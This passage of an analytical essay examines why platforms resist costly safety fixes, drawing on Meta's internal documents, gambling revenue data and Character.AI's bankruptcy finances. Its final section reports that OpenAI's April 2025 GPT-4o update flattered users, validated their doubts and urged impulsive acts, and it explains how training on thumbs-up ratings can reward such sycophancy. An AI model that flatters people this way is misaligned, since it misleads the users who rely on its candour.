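Instagram did not extend private accounts to all teenagers until it introduced Teen Accounts, which Meta announced in September 2024 in *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024). Teen Accounts also limit who can message teenagers, and those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Axios' *Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes* (2024) reported that the change would likely affect more than 100 million accounts. The feared loss of 1.5 million users a year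 is about 1.5% of that number, though the two figures come from different years.

### Whether teenagers left

It's still unclear whether the feared loss occurred. After the 2021 launch, one employee wrote in a message that the change had a terrible effect on teenagers' engagement and retention and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". But this is one person's complaint, without figures, about a setting that left most teenagers' accounts unchanged.

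The school districts' lawyers say that their right to demand documents ended before they could examine the effects of Teen Accounts. In April 2025 Meta added restrictions on live video and began extending Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger, and by June Teen Accounts had reached every country where Instagram operates. Meta would probably have hesitated to expand the program if it had been losing teenagers in large numbers. But by then it was facing lawsuits from dozens of states, so it may have been willing to accept a loss of users that it had refused in 2020.

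The protections may also be weaker than they look, which would reduce their effect on engagement. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an After Babel article strongly critical of the company, describes a 2025 test of 47 of the safety features by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. They found that 64% were easy to get around or no longer available. So even if few teenagers left, stronger protections might reduce engagement more.

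Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Axios that Teen Accounts were a business decision that would earn parents' trust. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, he testified that Instagram made less money from teenagers than from any other age group, and that he could hardly imagine a case in which putting safety first was bad for revenue (Fortune, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that people who join young stay longer. Internal documents in the school districts' brief support this claim, describing people who joined Facebook at about 10 to 12 as having the highest long-term retention of any age group.

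This complicates the earlier suggestion that a growing company has more reason to fix problems because a scandal can put newcomers off. Growth also gives the company more reason to avoid a fix that makes newcomers less likely to become regular users.

Some evidence also supports Mosseri's view. A 2023 Instagram presentation described problematic use as "a driver of churn", meaning a reason that users leave. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), citing the presentation, reports that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The income a company loses this way, by leaving a harm in place, is the retention loss D. But the comparison doesn't prove that the interference made them leave, and some people who delete an app reinstall it a week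 later.

### Take a Break

Take a Break, the Meta fix aimed most directly at dependence, prompts people to stop after they have been scrolling for a while. Instagram introduced it in 2021 as an option that users had to find in the settings and turn on.

According to internal documents in Lieff Cabraser's brief, staff planned to "disregard" any version of a break reminder that caused a material fall in growth, engagement or revenue. They expected that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the opt-in version and that it would have no effect on time spent. A break reminder helps only if people use the app less, so rejecting versions that reduce use excludes all the ones that work.

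The team couldn't test a version that was on by default. Managers saw such features as a "one-way door" because removing a safety feature after launch would look bad. Concern for reputation usually favors a fix, but here it discouraged the company from measuring how much a fix would reduce engagement.

Few people turned the reminders on. The school districts put the share at 0.45%, while George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, testified that it was 0.165%. The estimates may differ because they cover different groups or dates. Meta told the public that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, which may well be true but describes a tiny group. In August 2026 Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed an estimate that only 1–2% of teenagers would use an opt-in safety feature (Michigan Public, 2026).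 He also said that no single feature would solve the problem and that Meta had to do many things that add up.

### Beauty filters and the 2018 ranking change

Meta rejected some fixes because it predicted losses, which it apparently had not measured. In October 2019 it temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It then consulted 18 experts, and a large majority recommended keeping the ban because of known risks to body image and mental health.

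Several senior executives, including Mosseri, supported disabling the filters, according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, which relies on a CNN report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overruled them. From May 2020 people could again make and share the filters, though Instagram would not promote them in its gallery. According to an internal document, the considerations included growth and competition, and any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. At the Los Angeles trial, a lawyer asked Mosseri whether executives had weighed growth against well-being (Swift, 2026, *Instagram chief defends youth protections in California addictive-design trial*).

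The harm from Facebook's 2018 ranking change came from the measure the company was trying to increase. The change favored posts likely to draw comments and reshares, which Facebook hoped would encourage contact between friends and family. Haugen later argued that a system built to maximize such reactions will keep favoring polarizing and hateful posts, because people react to them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from the documents she leaked, that staff had proposed removing the extra weight given to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for some political and health content, but Zuckerberg resisted extending it if that would noticeably reduce interaction.

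A company in this position has a measurement problem as well as a financial one. If it counts angry comments as successes, a fix that reduces them looks like a failure even when users like it.

### Project Mercury

Meta could measure a change in time spent to within a quarter of a percent, but it had much less precise information about harm. Project Mercury was an attempt to measure harm more precisely. In late 2019, its researchers designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The researchers thought this design was much better than those of earlier outside studies.

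In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to an internal presentation. Meta then ended the project. Internally, it said that negative news coverage of the company had biased participants' answers. The school districts allege that Meta buried evidence that its products caused harm. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, Insurance Journal reported.

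Meta's objection has some merit. People know whether they have given up Facebook, and someone who has read that it causes depression may expect to feel better without it. Any study that asks people to stop using a product has this weakness, including the ChatGPT experiment by Zhao and colleagues. But the researchers in the Facebook study knew about this problem from the start and could have tried to estimate the bias, for instance by asking participants beforehand what they expected. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked whether perception could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

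A one-week pilot can't establish how much harm Facebook does over several years. But without a full study, an employee arguing for a fix like Daisy had to weigh a 1% loss of revenue against a small change in survey answers.

### How Meta rewarded its staff

Testimony from a second trial in 2026, which four states brought in Oakland, California, helps explain why these comparisons tended to favor engagement. Béjar had worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021. He told the jury that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on the number of users and how much time they spent there. He said safety was "an afterthought". Ortutay (2026) reports his testimony in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*.

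According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, Volichenko testified that his safety team at Meta had limited freedom to test and launch features that would really help teenagers. When he raised the low use of the team's tools, he said, his manager told him not to worry because the team existed partly to protect Meta from future lawsuits.

Both men testified for the states, and neither had worked at Meta since 2023. Meta rejected the states' claims, and the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide. Still, their testimony fits the documents fairly well. Only the growth team, which had the most to lose from private accounts, opposed them in August 2020. If Béjar is right about pay, an employee could have lost part of a bonus for proposing a fix that would have benefited Meta as a whole.

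### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

The Meta documents cover only one company and come mostly from its opponents in court, so outside experiments are a useful check. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested a fix without a platform's help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, who weren't told when the hiding began. A post or comment counted as toxic if an algorithm predicted that at least three in ten people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

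The extension hid about 7% of what users would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and they saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. The average toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

These losses are much larger than Daisy's, but a platform might lose less because it could replace the removed posts with other content, which the extension did not do. The researchers argue that the loss did not come only from disturbing the feed, because an earlier Facebook experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources without reducing time spent. The participants were also heavy desktop users, while most people use social media on their phones, so the losses may not be typical.

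In a second experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they weren't paid to. There was also some evidence that people would want more money to read hateful posts again than similar neutral ones. Profane posts didn't have this effect, and people found them more entertaining. The hateful posts therefore seem to have engaged people without pleasing them. These results support Banchio and colleagues' assumption that harmful content raises engagement.

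People in the first experiment also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, especially other social media such as Reddit. Mosseri's colleagues had feared something similar when they discussed beauty filters. A platform that makes a fix therefore takes the whole loss in engagement, while its users may find the same harm elsewhere.

How much engagement a company loses depends heavily on the fix. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the recommendation algorithm with posts chosen at random. People saw 27% less toxic content, but their use of the app fell by 35%. Random selection removed nearly everything useful about the feed along with some of the toxic content. A more selective design, tested on the social network Bluesky, exposed people to less contentious content and they still enjoyed the platform, according to Northwestern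 University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), though people can enjoy a platform just as much and still use it less.

### Fewer notifications

In the best-known counterexample, Facebook sent some users only the relevant notifications. Meta reported that those users opened the app less at first but later used it more than before. One plausible explanation is that people who receive fewer pointless alerts pay more attention to the rest and are less likely to turn them all off. A company that ended the test early would probably have rejected a fix that eventually increased use.

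Meta has since reported similar results on Instagram. Meta (2022) described a model that predicts which notifications will cause a visit that wouldn't otherwise happen. By sending mainly those, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. In 2025 it added a penalty for repetitive notifications, which again reduced the daily number, and people clicked on a larger share of them, according to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025).

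These changes cut unnecessary notifications, but they may do little to reduce dependence. The 2022 model drops alerts to people who would have opened Instagram anyway and keeps the ones that bring in people who would have stayed away. The alerts it keeps are the ones that harm a teenager trying to sleep. An internal study in the school districts' brief looked at teenagers who spent at least 25 minutes on Instagram every night between midnight and 4 a.m. More than a third of that use followed a notification received in the previous five minutes.

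Instagram also built Quiet Mode, which temporarily silences notifications. A former employee who helped develop it testified that Meta weakened it out of concern for growth and usage. Meta launched it in 2023 as another opt-in setting, and 0.26% of users turned it on.

### How long a test has to run

YouTube saw a similar pattern to the notification result when it lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how technology companies run such tests, reports that people were watching 0.5% less three weeks later, but more than a comparison group by the third month. People may need time to find better videos, or to notice that the site is more worth visiting.

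Facebook ran a similar test in reverse. It switched off some of the quality rules in its ranking for a random group of users, and the rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads mattered most. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. Those figures make clickbait look good for business in the short term, but it might not be over a longer period. The same review cites earlier evidence that signs of quality can increase long-term retention even when they go with lower predicted engagement.

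Short tests can also have the sign right and the size wrong. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest follows the same pattern, a test shows this fraction of the final effect after t months:

1 − (1/2)^t

A change that will eventually reduce daily users by 2% then shows a loss of about 0.6% after two weeks, 1% after a month and 1.75% after three months. Gains appear just as gradually, so a short test understates both the losses from fixes that drive people away and the gains from fixes that keep them.

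Longer tests would therefore not always favor the fix. Several platforms have kept some users on feeds ordered mainly by time instead of by predicted engagement. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, and the difference lasted for months or years, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Becker and Murphy's theory likewise predicts that losses grow over time when people valued what the fix removed. YouTube's result suggests the opposite for content that people click on but don't much value.

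So it probably matters whether dependent users in particular come back after a fix or leave for good. Daisy's results separate teenagers from adults, but they don't separate dependent users from everyone else. Meta could have made that distinction. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about loss of control and harm to their lives, and matched their answers to records of their activity on the site over the previous month. It classed 3.1% of them as having a severe problem.

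## Whether dependent users are profitable in gambling apps and in AI

Meta could not have worked out what a fix for those users would cost from Facebook's figure of 3.1% alone. They brought in about 3% of its income if they saw as many ads as everyone else, but about a quarter if they saw ten times as many.

Revenue concentration is the degree to which a small share of users supplies a large share of income. In the worked example, the fix cost the company 30% of its income from dependent users and 2% of its income from everyone else. If dependent users supply a fraction s of revenue, the fix therefore loses

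0.30 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)

of the total. That is 3.4% when s is 5%, 16% when s is half, and about 24% when s is 80%. The number of dependent users doesn't appear in the formula. It matters more on the other side of the decision, because harming more people means more possible lawsuits and bad news stories. So a company has the least reason to make a fix when it has a few dependent users who each pay a great deal.

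### How concentrated gambling revenue is

Online gambling is the clearest case because every bet goes through an account, so a company knows exactly what each customer has lost. *Patterns of Play*, a study by researchers at the University of Liverpool and NatCen, a British research institute, used a year of records from seven large operators, covering about 140,000 accounts. It found that 5% of accounts supplied 86% of the revenue from betting.

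Part of that figure comes from how gambling companies count revenue, as the money customers stake minus the money they win back. Suppose one customer loses $90, another loses $30 and a third wins $20. The company keeps $100, so the biggest loser supplies 90% of its revenue but only 75% of the money customers lost. The records also track accounts rather than people, and heavy gamblers often hold accounts with several companies, so revenue may be even more concentrated when counted by person.

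American records look similar. Wayne Taylor, Daniel McCarthy and Kenneth Wilbur studied more than 700,000 online gamblers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the 3% of them who lost the most accounted for almost half of net revenue.

### How VIP schemes keep heavy losers

A VIP scheme gives a gambling company's most valuable customers special treatment. The company uses software to identify people who deposit or lose a lot, then assigns each of them a host. The host sends messages, offers free bets and tickets to sporting events, and may offer a new bonus when a customer stops betting. If the customer is trying to quit, the bonus can make quitting harder. The scheme reduces the retention loss D by bringing back customers who might otherwise have left because of their losses.

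The Guardian obtained findings by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, and published them in January 2020. At one company, VIP customers were 2% of all customers and made 83% of deposits. The Commission estimated that 8% of VIPs were problem gamblers, about eleven times the rate in the general population. Two months later, the Commission announced that Betway, an online betting company, would pay £11.6 million for failings in its dealings with VIPs. Betway had let one VIP deposit £8 million and lose £4 million over four years without properly checking where the money came from.

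The Commission tightened its rules that October. Before making a customer a VIP, companies now have to check that the customer can afford to gamble and shows no signs of harm. They must also make a named senior manager responsible for the scheme. The number of VIPs had already fallen by 70% before the change, according to the Commission. Companies apparently found it worthwhile to shrink the schemes under regulatory scrutiny, regardless of what the schemes earned.

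In the United States, people who lost heavily have begun to sue. Amit Patel, who stole about $22 million from the Jacksonville Jaguars while working for the football team, sued FanDuel in 2024. He alleges that his host contacted him up to 100 times a day and that the company gave him more than $1.1 million in gambling credits. In 2025 the city of Baltimore sued FanDuel and DraftKings, alleging that they use customers' data to identify problem gamblers and aim promotions at them. Patel has an obvious reason to blame someone else, but FanDuel's records can settle much of his dispute because they show what the host sent and when.

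### Heavy spending and disordered gambling

The 86% in *Patterns of Play* is not the share of revenue that comes from dependent people, because account records show losses but not income or distress. A rich man can lose $50,000 a year on football and enjoy it without having a disorder, while a student can ruin herself by losing $3,000.

Estimates from surveys, in which people are asked directly about distress, are lower but still large. A 2024 study for the state of Connecticut by the consultancy Gemini Research estimated that problem gamblers, fewer than 2% of adults, supplied about half of sports betting revenue and a much smaller share of gambling revenue overall. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines. In 2020, a committee of Britain's House of Lords attributed 60% of industry profits to a broader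 group that included people at risk of a gambling problem. These estimates are based on small numbers of problem gamblers, who may not remember their losses well.

Gambling companies reply that most of their best customers can afford what they lose. The Commission's own estimate partly supports this, since it implies that 92% of VIPs were not problem gamblers. The companies also point out that problem gambling is rare among customers overall. The Swedish operator Kindred reported that only about 3–4% of its revenue came from high-risk customers.

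Sampling error alone can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Kindred's software could count only the people it flagged, and a company that intervenes early will earn less from them. Survey researchers count everyone whose answers pass a threshold, including people no operator has noticed. The true share probably lies between the two figures and differs by game. Even if 1% of customers produced only 20% of revenue, each of them would bring in about 25 times as much as the average other customer.

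### Norway's loss limits

Norway has gone further than most countries in limiting what heavy gamblers can lose. It banned privately run slot machines in July 2007. Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, then introduced its own machines, which required a personal card and at first limited each player's losses to 400 kroner a day and 2,200 a month. In 2016 it capped each customer's losses across its games at 20,000 kroner a month, then about $2,400. It has since set a much lower limit for the youngest adults.

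A loss limit reduces revenue almost entirely from the customers who lose the most. Norsk Tipping's limit of 20,000 kroner a month doesn't affect someone who loses 500, but it cuts the company's revenue by 40,000 from someone who would otherwise have lost 60,000. A private company with revenue as concentrated as it is in Britain would be very reluctant to adopt a limit unless its competitors did too.

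Norwegians spent far less on the new machines than on the old ones. The sociologist Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after the 2007 ban and found that they gambled less often and had fewer problems, with little sign that they had moved to other games. But her surveys covered the removal of machines, so they are only indirect evidence about limits. An online customer who reaches the limit can open a foreign site within minutes.

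National surveys by the University of Bergen found that the share of Norwegians who were problem gamblers fell from 1.4% in 2019 to 0.6% in 2022. The limits may have contributed to the fall, but Norway was also restricting foreign companies' television advertising and blocking payments to them, and the pandemic had disrupted gambling between the two surveys. Norway treats the limits and the blocking as parts of one policy, which makes sense because without the blocking, Norsk Tipping could lose the revenue from its heaviest customers while they kept losing the same money elsewhere.

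### Why a heavy chatbot user can lose money

Once a betting app is running, another bet costs the company almost nothing. A chatbot, by contrast, uses computing power for every reply. If a subscriber pays p dollars a month, uses the chatbot for h hours and costs k dollars an hour to serve, the company keeps

p − k × h

before its other expenses. Suppose the fee is $20 and an hour costs 10 cents. The lonely man talks to his companion for four hours a night, or 120 hours a month. He costs $12, so the company keeps $8. The most profitable subscriber is one who pays and forgets about the app.

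Suppose a fix cuts his use by a quarter. Serving him then costs $9, and the company keeps $11. If many subscribers are like him, the fix raises profit unless more than 27% of them cancel. A company that sells flat subscriptions can therefore gain from a fix that an advertising business would resist, because the fix lowers its computing bill.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it much more than expected. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes an essay by Ethan Ding about a startup that charges $20 a month and breaks even, expecting computing costs to fall tenfold within a year and leave it a 90% margin. Ding argues that this plan fails because the computing cost of serving customers rises instead. Cheaper models do little to prevent this if users want the newest one and give it longer tasks.

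Companies can respond by capping use or charging for it. A cap saves money on every heavy user, dependent or not. A charge per message does the opposite, because a user who can't stop then pays for every extra hour, much as a gambler does. In-app purchases work in the same way, and so does an expensive plan whose main attraction is a higher limit. Advertising earns a dollars for each hour of use, so the company keeps

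(a − k) × h

from a free user. If an hour of ads earns less than an hour of computing costs, the company loses more the longer he stays. Once ads earn more than that, every extra hour adds to profit. A company could cross that line without changing anything about its chatbot, simply because computing became cheaper.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Its more expensive plans stayed ad-free. The ads are labeled and appear below the chatbot's answers. OpenAI says the ads do not affect those answers, that it does not sell conversations to advertisers, and that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

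When OpenAI announced the test, it also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In August 2025, before it had ads, it had similarly written that it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed.

If OpenAI follows the policy, its teams have less reason to design for hours of use, because they can't set hours as a target. But the policy covers only OpenAI's targets, and advertising income still grows with use. OpenAI can also change the policy, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is following it.

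Dependent users may not be the ones advertisers most want to reach, since someone comparing running shoes is much closer to a purchase than someone talking about his loneliness. If OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about mental health, it may earn very little from the lonely user's long conversations at night. An ad-funded companion app can't rely on ads in less personal conversations instead, because nearly all of its conversations are personal.

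### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI has tried subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and a court has made much of its accounting public. It also made one of the largest fixes any chatbot company has attempted. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the company said on October 29, 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Until then, it limited how long they could chat, starting at two hours a day.

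Character AI was under pressure from lawmakers and from families suing it over harm to their children. It did not expect its ban on under-18 chat to be popular. Earlier protections, including filtered characters, fewer romantic conversations and notifications about time spent, had already driven away much of its under-18 user base, according to *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, expected to lose more. Teenagers could still read their old chats and make videos and stories with the characters. But Anand acknowledged to The Verge, in an article techyes reposted as *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on those features.

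SiliconANGLE (2025) put the share affected at about 10% of 20 million users. Later court papers suggest a similar share. State attorneys general cited 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18 (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026), and the company's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts in all (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The 2.1 million excludes children who had lied about their age.

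The effect on total use is harder to establish. By October 2026 the company was reporting about 12 million monthly users, 40% below the figure of 20 million. Losing every declared teenager and nobody else would have reduced the total by only about 10%. But the states were citing more than 20 million monthly users that same month, so the two numbers may rest on different definitions or dates. 404 Media reported that the company had also tightened its limits on free users and replaced several models that people liked, either of which could have driven adults away.

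The ban may not have cost Character.AI any money. The company was spending about $10 million a month on computing in 2025. If under-18s were a tenth of users and used a tenth of that computing, they cost $1 million a month. Monthly revenue has never exceeded about $5.3 million, so a tenth of it would have been at most about $530,000, and teenagers probably paid less than adults. The ban would then have saved more in computing than it lost in revenue, although the earlier protections had probably reduced both amounts.

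If that is right, the company could have acted sooner at little monthly cost. The most likely reason it didn't is that a young company uses its growth to attract investors. A teenager who costs more than he pays still counts as a user when the company seeks funding, and he may subscribe at 19, but lawsuits turned such users into a liability.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) said that the ban also did not address the design features that encourage emotional dependence in adults as well as children.

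### What Character.AI earned from two hours a day

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The next day its new chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration about its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the declaration. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds figures that the news site 404 Media took from the same document.

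| Monthly amount | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $13.8 million (2024), $10 million (2025) | $7.0 million (average, January–August) |
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August) |
| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Operating loss | | $8–9 million (August) |

When revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, computing cost about $7 million a month, so the gap had narrowed to less than $2 million. The company had by then moved to cheaper processors and begun adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Reports often compare the peak revenue with the $10 million computing bill, but that bill is from 2025.

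According to the declaration, active users spent about 120 minutes a day on the app, enough that a social media company would expect to do very well. In August, Character.AI took in about 44 cents per monthly user and spent about 58 cents per user on computing. Advertising covered about 36% of its computing costs. On these averages, the company still lost money on each extra hour a free user spent, though considerably less than when the ads began.

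Subscribers supplied more than half of revenue. If each paid the advertised $9.99 a month, the price given in PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, there were about 280,000 of them, or a little over 2% of monthly users. The true number could be higher or lower, since some people may have paid a discounted annual price and app stores may have taken a share before the company counted its income.

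Measured by share of users, Character.AI's revenue is nearly as concentrated as gambling revenue, but each person can pay far less. A dependent subscriber on the flat plan pays about $120 a year, however much they use the app, while Betway's VIP lost an average of £1 million a year. Losing a few hundred of its most attached users would barely have affected Character.AI's income, but losing that many VIPs would noticeably reduce a gambling company's income.

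Heavy subscribers probably still made money for Character.AI. If all 12 million users spent two hours a day on the app, they would use it for 720 million hours a month, and computing would cost about one cent an hour. Most people don't open an app every day, so the true hourly cost may be several times higher. Even at five cents an hour, a subscriber would need to chat for 200 hours a month, or more than six and a half hours a day, before the computing cost as much as the subscription fee. Premium features such as voice calls may cost more to run, but the company seems to have lost money mainly on people who did not pay.

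The company was trying to change that. It launched ads in mid-2025, added in-app purchases in early 2026 and signed a revenue-sharing agreement with a large advertising provider in March 2026. Advertising income grew fivefold in 13 months. In-app purchases could have earned much more from the most attached users, but they had made little visible difference by August. Subscriptions and advertising account for the whole $5.3 million, so purchases were either very small or included in the subscription figure.

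### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application that Bot Mutiny quotes, it said that its high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators had left it unable to generate enough cash. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, its legal costs contributed, but the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

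The figures suggest that computing and other costs both contributed to the loss. With revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8–9 million, the company spent roughly $13–14 million in August. If August was an average month, about $7 million of that went to computing and about $2.5 million to pay and benefits. The remaining $4–5 million covered everything else, including lawyers and marketing. Free computing would not quite have eliminated the loss, and neither would cutting every cost except computing and staff.

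Harm to users also made it harder for Character.AI to raise money to cover its losses. Rijo interprets the declaration to mean that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised money, while Google and Meta can support their chatbots with advertising income from other products. Character.AI was worth $1 billion in 2023, but by 2025 it was looking for a buyer or new funding. Many employees left because they doubted it would survive.

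Companion chatbots may therefore still be able to make money from attached users. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. That is revenue, not profit, and other companies also have to pay for computing. But a company with similarly attached users could do better financially if it had fewer free users, cheaper models or higher prices.

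The company was losing money long before the under-18 ban, and its revenue was highest nine months after the ban took effect, so the ban is not to blame either.

### The December sale

Character.AI announced on December 2, 2026 that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, and for certain legal claims. Neither sale is final. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both deals at the end of the month.

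The buyer would also receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, so that those users can carry on where they left off. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reported in November that a coalition of 42 attorneys general had asked the court to stop the sale of chat histories. The company replied that it was not selling data to a data buyer and that the deal would not include the accounts or data of users under 18.

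The price is about six months of revenue at August's rate and less than four months of losses at that month's rate, assuming an average loss of $8.5 million. That is very little for an app whose users spend two hours a day on it, and it suggests that bidders gave much weight to the costs and perhaps to the legal risk. Smirks and Pangs will therefore have to cut costs quickly or earn more from each user. Tighter limits on free chat will save money by reducing use of the app. If the company relies on more ads and purchases instead, the adults who find it hardest to stop could become its most valuable customers.

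## How user approval and retention shape a model in training and testing

A chatbot can become harder to leave without anyone at the company intending it. Managers choose which measurements to use, and training and testing then favor whatever behavior improves them, even if nobody planned it.

### From a thumbs-up to a release

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister and asks whether he was right to stop speaking to her. The chatbot could ask how the quarrel looked from her side, but it tells him he was protecting himself, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. Many other users do the same when the chatbot sides with them in their own quarrels. If the company trains on those ratings, the model becomes slightly more likely to take the user's side, even when the user was in the wrong.

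Companies usually combine several scores in training. Let m be an answer's score for accuracy and for following the company's guidelines, and t its score for how much users like it. If the company gives the second a weight of w, the total is

(1 − w) × m + w × t

Suppose the candid answer scores 1.0 on m and 0.2 on t, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With these invented numbers, the flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 0.36. This can happen without anyone lowering the company's standards, because the candid answer still scores higher for accuracy, but accuracy counts for less.

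A/B tests can then push the model in the same direction if the company releases whichever version gets the best ratings or brings the most people back. Even if the company never trained on user ratings, picking the winners of many such tests would gradually favor any trait that brings people back, for good reasons or bad.

User approval can mislead a company in training and testing when people like something that is bad for them and nobody measures the harm separately. Each step is sensible on its own, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a version that people like is usually better.

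### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI explained it briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Neither account includes the test results or the weights used in training, but OpenAI admits a mistake in both, which makes them more credible than most of what companies write about their own products.

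The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the clicks are the most likely cause but not a proven one.

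OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The new version generally did well in automated tests on stored prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

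Experienced OpenAI staff also chat with each new model before launch, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers weighed this vague unease against favorable numbers and launched the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

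It is a little puzzling that people liked this version in tests but reacted so badly to it within a weekend. OpenAI attributed the reaction to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is plausible, since praise that pleases someone once may annoy them by the twentieth time. It is also possible that most users still liked the new version and a minority complained loudly.

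### Why OpenAI could reverse it in days

This fix cost OpenAI unusually little. The company still had the old version, so it did not have to train anything, and editing a system prompt costs almost nothing. Users had lived with the new behavior for less than a week, so very few can have come to depend on it, and the income at risk (U in the earlier inequality) must have been small. The reputational loss R was growing quickly, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and the flattery was obvious to those who had no attachment to it. When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o itself, which people had been using for more than a year, many of them protested.

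The rollback of the April 2025 update reversed a sudden worsening within days, but the version OpenAI restored had probably already been flattering some people into strange beliefs. In March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

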